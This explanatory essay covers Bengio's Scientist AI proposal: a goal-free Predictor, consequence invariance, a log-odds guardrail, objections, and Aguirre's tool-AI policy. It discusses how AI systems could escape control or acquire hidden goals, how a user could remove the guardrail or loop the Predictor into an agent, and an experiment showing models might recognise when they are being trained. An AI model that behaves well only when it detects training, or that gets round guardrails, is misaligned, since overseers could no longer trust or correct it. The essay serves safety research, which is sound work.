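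Nobody can list every theory, so Bengio and colleagues plan to train neural networks to approximate these sums. They acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried the relevant methods only on narrow subjects, with short theories and networks much smaller than the leading AI models.

### Separating claims from facts

Most training data consists of what people have written, which may be false. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to address this through contextualization. A program would rewrite the training data so that measurements, proofs and the results of computations appear as facts, and almost everything else appears as a record that somebody said it.

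For example, suppose a company announces that its drug works. The record that it made the announcement is true either way, and the drug's effect is a hidden cause that the system has to infer. If one such drug in ten works, and companies announce success for 90% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that don't, the probability that this one works is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

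An ordinary language model learns to continue the text as people would, and so might simply repeat the claim.

The 2026 version calls the trained system the Predictor. It can answer immediately or use an Explainer, a component that suggests intermediate statements such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor then estimates how likely each statement is to be true and combines the results. LawZero describes the combination as "a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator", which is close to generate-and-verify. But unlike an evaluator that counts the bins in a packing problem, the Predictor is a trained network and can be wrong about the statements it checks.

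### What makes a system agentic

Bengio and colleagues describe three pillars of agency: affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness. Each comes in degrees. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Goal-directedness means preferring one state of the world to another when nothing in the evidence requires it. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program trained only to label pictures accurately has no such preference, but it gains one if its developers give mistakes about one label twice the weight of others.

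The Scientist AI proposal rests on the argument that a system needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act in order to escape human control, so removing one of them should prevent most disasters of this kind. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence and restricts the other two. Its only action is to report a probability, and its training is meant to give it no goals. Restricting both is safer than restricting one because neither restriction is likely to be complete.

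According to the Scientist AI proposal, ordinary models can acquire goals in two ways. They learn to imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and further training rewards them for answers that people approve of. By this account, the generator in a score-only system might already have goals when it is frozen, and freezing would only preserve them.

The 2025 plan includes several measures against agency that nobody intended:

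- The training objective depends on a fixed set of data, so the system cannot improve its training score by changing the world.
- Each question has one correct probability, which leaves no room to choose a convenient answer. The system rejects contradictory questions, because a probability conditional on something impossible is undefined and any answer would fit.
- People can ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, as Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle does.
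- The system keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry a plan from one to the next.
- A theory with a hidden agenda would be longer than an honest one and would therefore start with a lower weight.

The last measure is probably the weakest, because it assumes that an agenda takes many bits to describe. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research.

### The 2026 safety argument

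The second paper develops the first measure into a requirement called consequence invariance. Training may use data about past events, and the Predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers. But training may never favour one version of the Predictor over another because of what happened after people used its answers.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its use, even with a safety check, would raise the risk of a specified harm beyond a set threshold. They prove, under stated conditions, that

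P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones that fit the data equally well, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share.

They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan requires the Predictor to understate the danger in six separate answers, and a random Predictor does so in each with probability 0.01. If the errors are independent, R is 0.01⁶, or 10⁻¹². Even if training made dangerous Predictors a thousand times more common, the probability of getting one would be at most 10⁻⁹. But if a single feature of the network could cause all six errors, R would be as large as the share of networks with that feature.

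The bound resembles Nq, the limit on harmful output in a search without feedback. Feedback weakens that limit by letting a search reach a harmful program in steps, and consequence invariance is meant to keep training from moving toward harm in the same way. It would not help if the features that make a Predictor dangerous also made it more accurate, because training rewards accuracy. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that any such overlap would be accidental and small. They argue that C and R are small but offer no measurements, so the theorem identifies what must be true without establishing it.

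### Restricting connections or removing goals

FunSearch uses the model its operator supplies and controls what happens to the output, whereas Scientist AI is meant to have no goals of its own, whatever people connect it to.

| Failure | Restricted connections, as in FunSearch | No goals, as intended for Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| A model with hidden aims acts on them | Possible only through its candidates | The model should have no such aims |
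| A model slants its advice to influence the reader | A program that only measures results ignores the advice | Training gives no reward for influence |
| A faulty program deletes files while it runs | A good sandbox contains the damage | Not prevented, since honest models make mistakes |
| A search selects an evaluator exploit | Not prevented | Not prevented, though the model could estimate whether the candidate does the real task |
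| Somebody adds internet access or laboratory machines | The protection is lost | The model should stay honest, but the combined system may be an agent |
| Somebody asks for help with a weapon | Not prevented unless the evaluator or a person refuses | Not prevented by honesty, so a separate check must refuse |

Building a model without goals depends on trust in the training process, because nobody can yet confirm from a large neural network's weights that it has no goals. An operator can confirm that a generator has no network connection by inspecting the software around it, so restricting connections is the better protection where a computer can score the result.

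Scientist AI would be most useful where no such score exists. Co-Scientist's tournament ranked leukaemia drugs by comparing the arguments for them and having a language model pick the ones it preferred. A reliable Predictor would instead estimate the probability that each drug works, with no incentive to make a weak proposal sound convincing. Its estimate could still be wrong if the published evidence were poor.

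### Choosing experiments

Bengio and colleagues describe a research cycle in which the system proposes several theories, suggests experiments that would distinguish between them, and updates its theories when the results arrive. People carry out or simulate the experiments. The value of an experiment is the uncertainty about the theories that it is expected to remove:

gain = H(T) − E[H(T | O)]

H(T) is the uncertainty about which theory is right, measured in bits, and O is the result of the experiment. The second term is the average uncertainty left after seeing the result.

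Suppose two theories about a yeast gene are equally likely, so the uncertainty is one bit. In experiment A, the yeast grows with probability 0.9 if the first theory is right and 0.1 if the second is. In experiment B, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. On average, experiment A removes 0.53 bits of the uncertainty and B removes only 0.03, so A is about 18 times as informative.

A separate network would learn to propose informative experiments. To train it, the system would invent an experiment, draw a theory from its current set, and simulate the result the theory predicts. It could do this many times without a laboratory. PoLARIS also used a statistical model to choose experiments, but its goal was brighter crystals, while Scientist AI's would be evidence about why something happens.

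The formula does not account for danger, and releasing a pathogen might be a very informative way to learn how it spreads. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have a second copy of the system check every proposal and reject any whose risk of harm is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives a similar example from software, in which an agent proposes to install a patch and the Predictor first estimates the benefits, harms and uncertainty.

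The 2026 paper defines this check, called the guardrail, by comparing the log-odds of harm with and without the proposed output. The system withholds the output if

ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

where p is the probability of harm if the output goes ahead, p₀ is the probability if it does not, and α is the limit. If a patch raises the chance of an outage from 1% to 2%, the difference is 0.70. With α = 0.5, the system would withhold the patch.

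The rule measures relative risk, which is sensible for rare disasters. An increase from one in a million to two in a million gives a value of 0.69, but an increase from 50% to 60% gives only 0.41, and the rule would allow it. An operator would have to set α separately for each kind of harm or add a limit on the total probability.

### Where agency could return

Choosing an experiment is a form of planning, even if a person carries it out. Bengio and colleagues accept that asking the system for plans could bring back the dangers of agents, even without an explicit reward. For instance, a system looking for informative results might propose tampering with its own data sources. They would exclude such experiments and have the system reason about a world in which its own computation is separate from the experiment.

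If machines replaced the people, the cycle as a whole would have all three pillars of agency. The machines would supply affordances, the growing set of results would serve as memory, and the search for information would act as a goal, though the model inside might still have no goals. The 2025 paper suggests that such agents may be acceptable if they are narrow, and gives a robotic system for drug discovery as an example. This again raises the question of which experiments the laboratory will carry out.

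A user could also deliberately build an agent by writing a program that asks the Predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next question and repeats. This loop could do serious harm even though the Predictor would be honest at every step. The guardrail could block these questions, but anyone with a private copy could remove it. Bengio and colleagues therefore also call for security measures, laws and international treaties.

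Bengio agreed in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the design is more compatible with agency than people had understood, and said he could have explained it better. The 2026 paper puts any agency in a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the Predictor and may use tools. People can read this code, and every consequential action must pass the guardrail. But the safety theorem does not cover agents built this way, or several Predictors working together.

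The scaffold must also make some choices that the Predictor cannot. Suppose depositors will empty a bank if a forecast puts its chance of failure above 50%. A published forecast of 5% might then be correct, but so might one of 95%, so accuracy alone cannot decide between them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that in LawZero's design the scaffold makes this choice under rules that people write in advance. Those rules contain preferences, such as avoiding bank failures, but an auditor can read them.

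Consequence invariance could also fail between versions. Results from one Predictor's use may enter the data for the next, which is reasonable if they are recorded as ordinary observations. But if a company kept whichever version its customers liked best, it would be selecting Predictors for their effect on people, which the requirement forbids. A commercial developer would therefore have to give up a routine way of improving its product.

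### Objections and evidence

One reader of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* wrote on the forum LessWrong that they doubted a powerful system could propose theories about the world without proposing some about itself. Errors in the system's model of the world, the reader added, could then have the same effect as lasting goals. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a post on the same forum, predicts that the system will fail in the same ways as agents and questions whether an AI that cannot model itself could still predict the world.

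The 2026 design answers part of this by accepting that its Predictor models the effects of its own answers. Safety depends instead on training that never rewards those effects. Bengio and colleagues argue that if a goal-seeking process developed inside the network anyway, it would have to either appear in the Explainer's statements, where people could find it, or distort many predictions in a coordinated way. They argue that such distortion would be rare and would usually make the Predictor less accurate. They concede that the problem is only partly solved, because the network might contain beliefs that it cannot express in words.

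Another difficulty is that the Predictor's training data will contain few confirmed facts outside mathematics and science. In other subjects, the Predictor has to learn what "X is true" means from data that nearly always takes the form "somebody said X". Bengio and colleagues would have the Explainer consider whether each recorded claim is true, which gives the Predictor practice in all subjects. They assume this practice will be enough, but say the assumption needs testing.

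*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI cannot reliably filter every harmful request to a more powerful agent, and asks why anyone would use the untrusted agent if the filter were equally capable. According to TRT World, Bengio agrees that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. One answer is that companies already have the agents, and a guardrail might reduce the risk while they go on using them. But this would mean training a second system on the scale of the leading models, which LawZero cannot afford. Bengio hopes that a smaller demonstration will persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for the full-scale system.

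There is little experimental evidence for the full design. The 2026 paper is theoretical and sets requirements for contextualization without giving a complete algorithm. As an intermediate test, it suggests retraining an existing language model on contextualized data and comparing its honesty and reasoning with those of ordinary models. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing power for training and testing the main components at scale.

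In a related experiment published by LawZero, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal signals of existing language models while the models read a particular sentence, either by switching off some of the signals or by adding random noise. They then asked the models to identify the sentence. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters often answered perfectly, and could learn from examples to tell the two disturbances apart. Developers sometimes switch off signals during training but not in normal use, so a model might be able to recognise that it is being trained. This is a reason to distrust good behaviour in training as evidence of good behaviour later. The experiment did not test whether Scientist AI would work.

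Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio told Fortune he was now very confident that people can build AI without hidden goals. He also acknowledged that most leading companies were still pursuing agents, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that economic pressure will keep pushing development toward them.

### Aguirre's case for tool AI as policy

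Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a funder of LawZero, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments should make this choice for the whole industry. He wants them to block development of the systems that worry him most, those that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He also wants them to encourage tool AI, which has at most two of these properties to a high degree and stays under human control.

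His measures include limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, and strict liability for developers of systems that combine all three properties. Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. This would raise the share of the damage that the developer has to pay for, which determines whether an agent is worth its risks to the operator.

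FunSearch would easily count as a tool, since it has little autonomy and works on one problem at a time. Scientist AI is a closer case because it is meant to be both general and highly intelligent. Only its lack of autonomy would keep it in the permitted group, and a user could make it autonomous by running it in a loop. Aguirre's limit on computing power would also apply to it as much as to an agent, although Bengio and colleagues expect it to become safer with more computing power. Regulators who wanted to keep the limit but let Scientist AI grow past it would need a way to verify that a large model was a disinterested predictor before exempting it.
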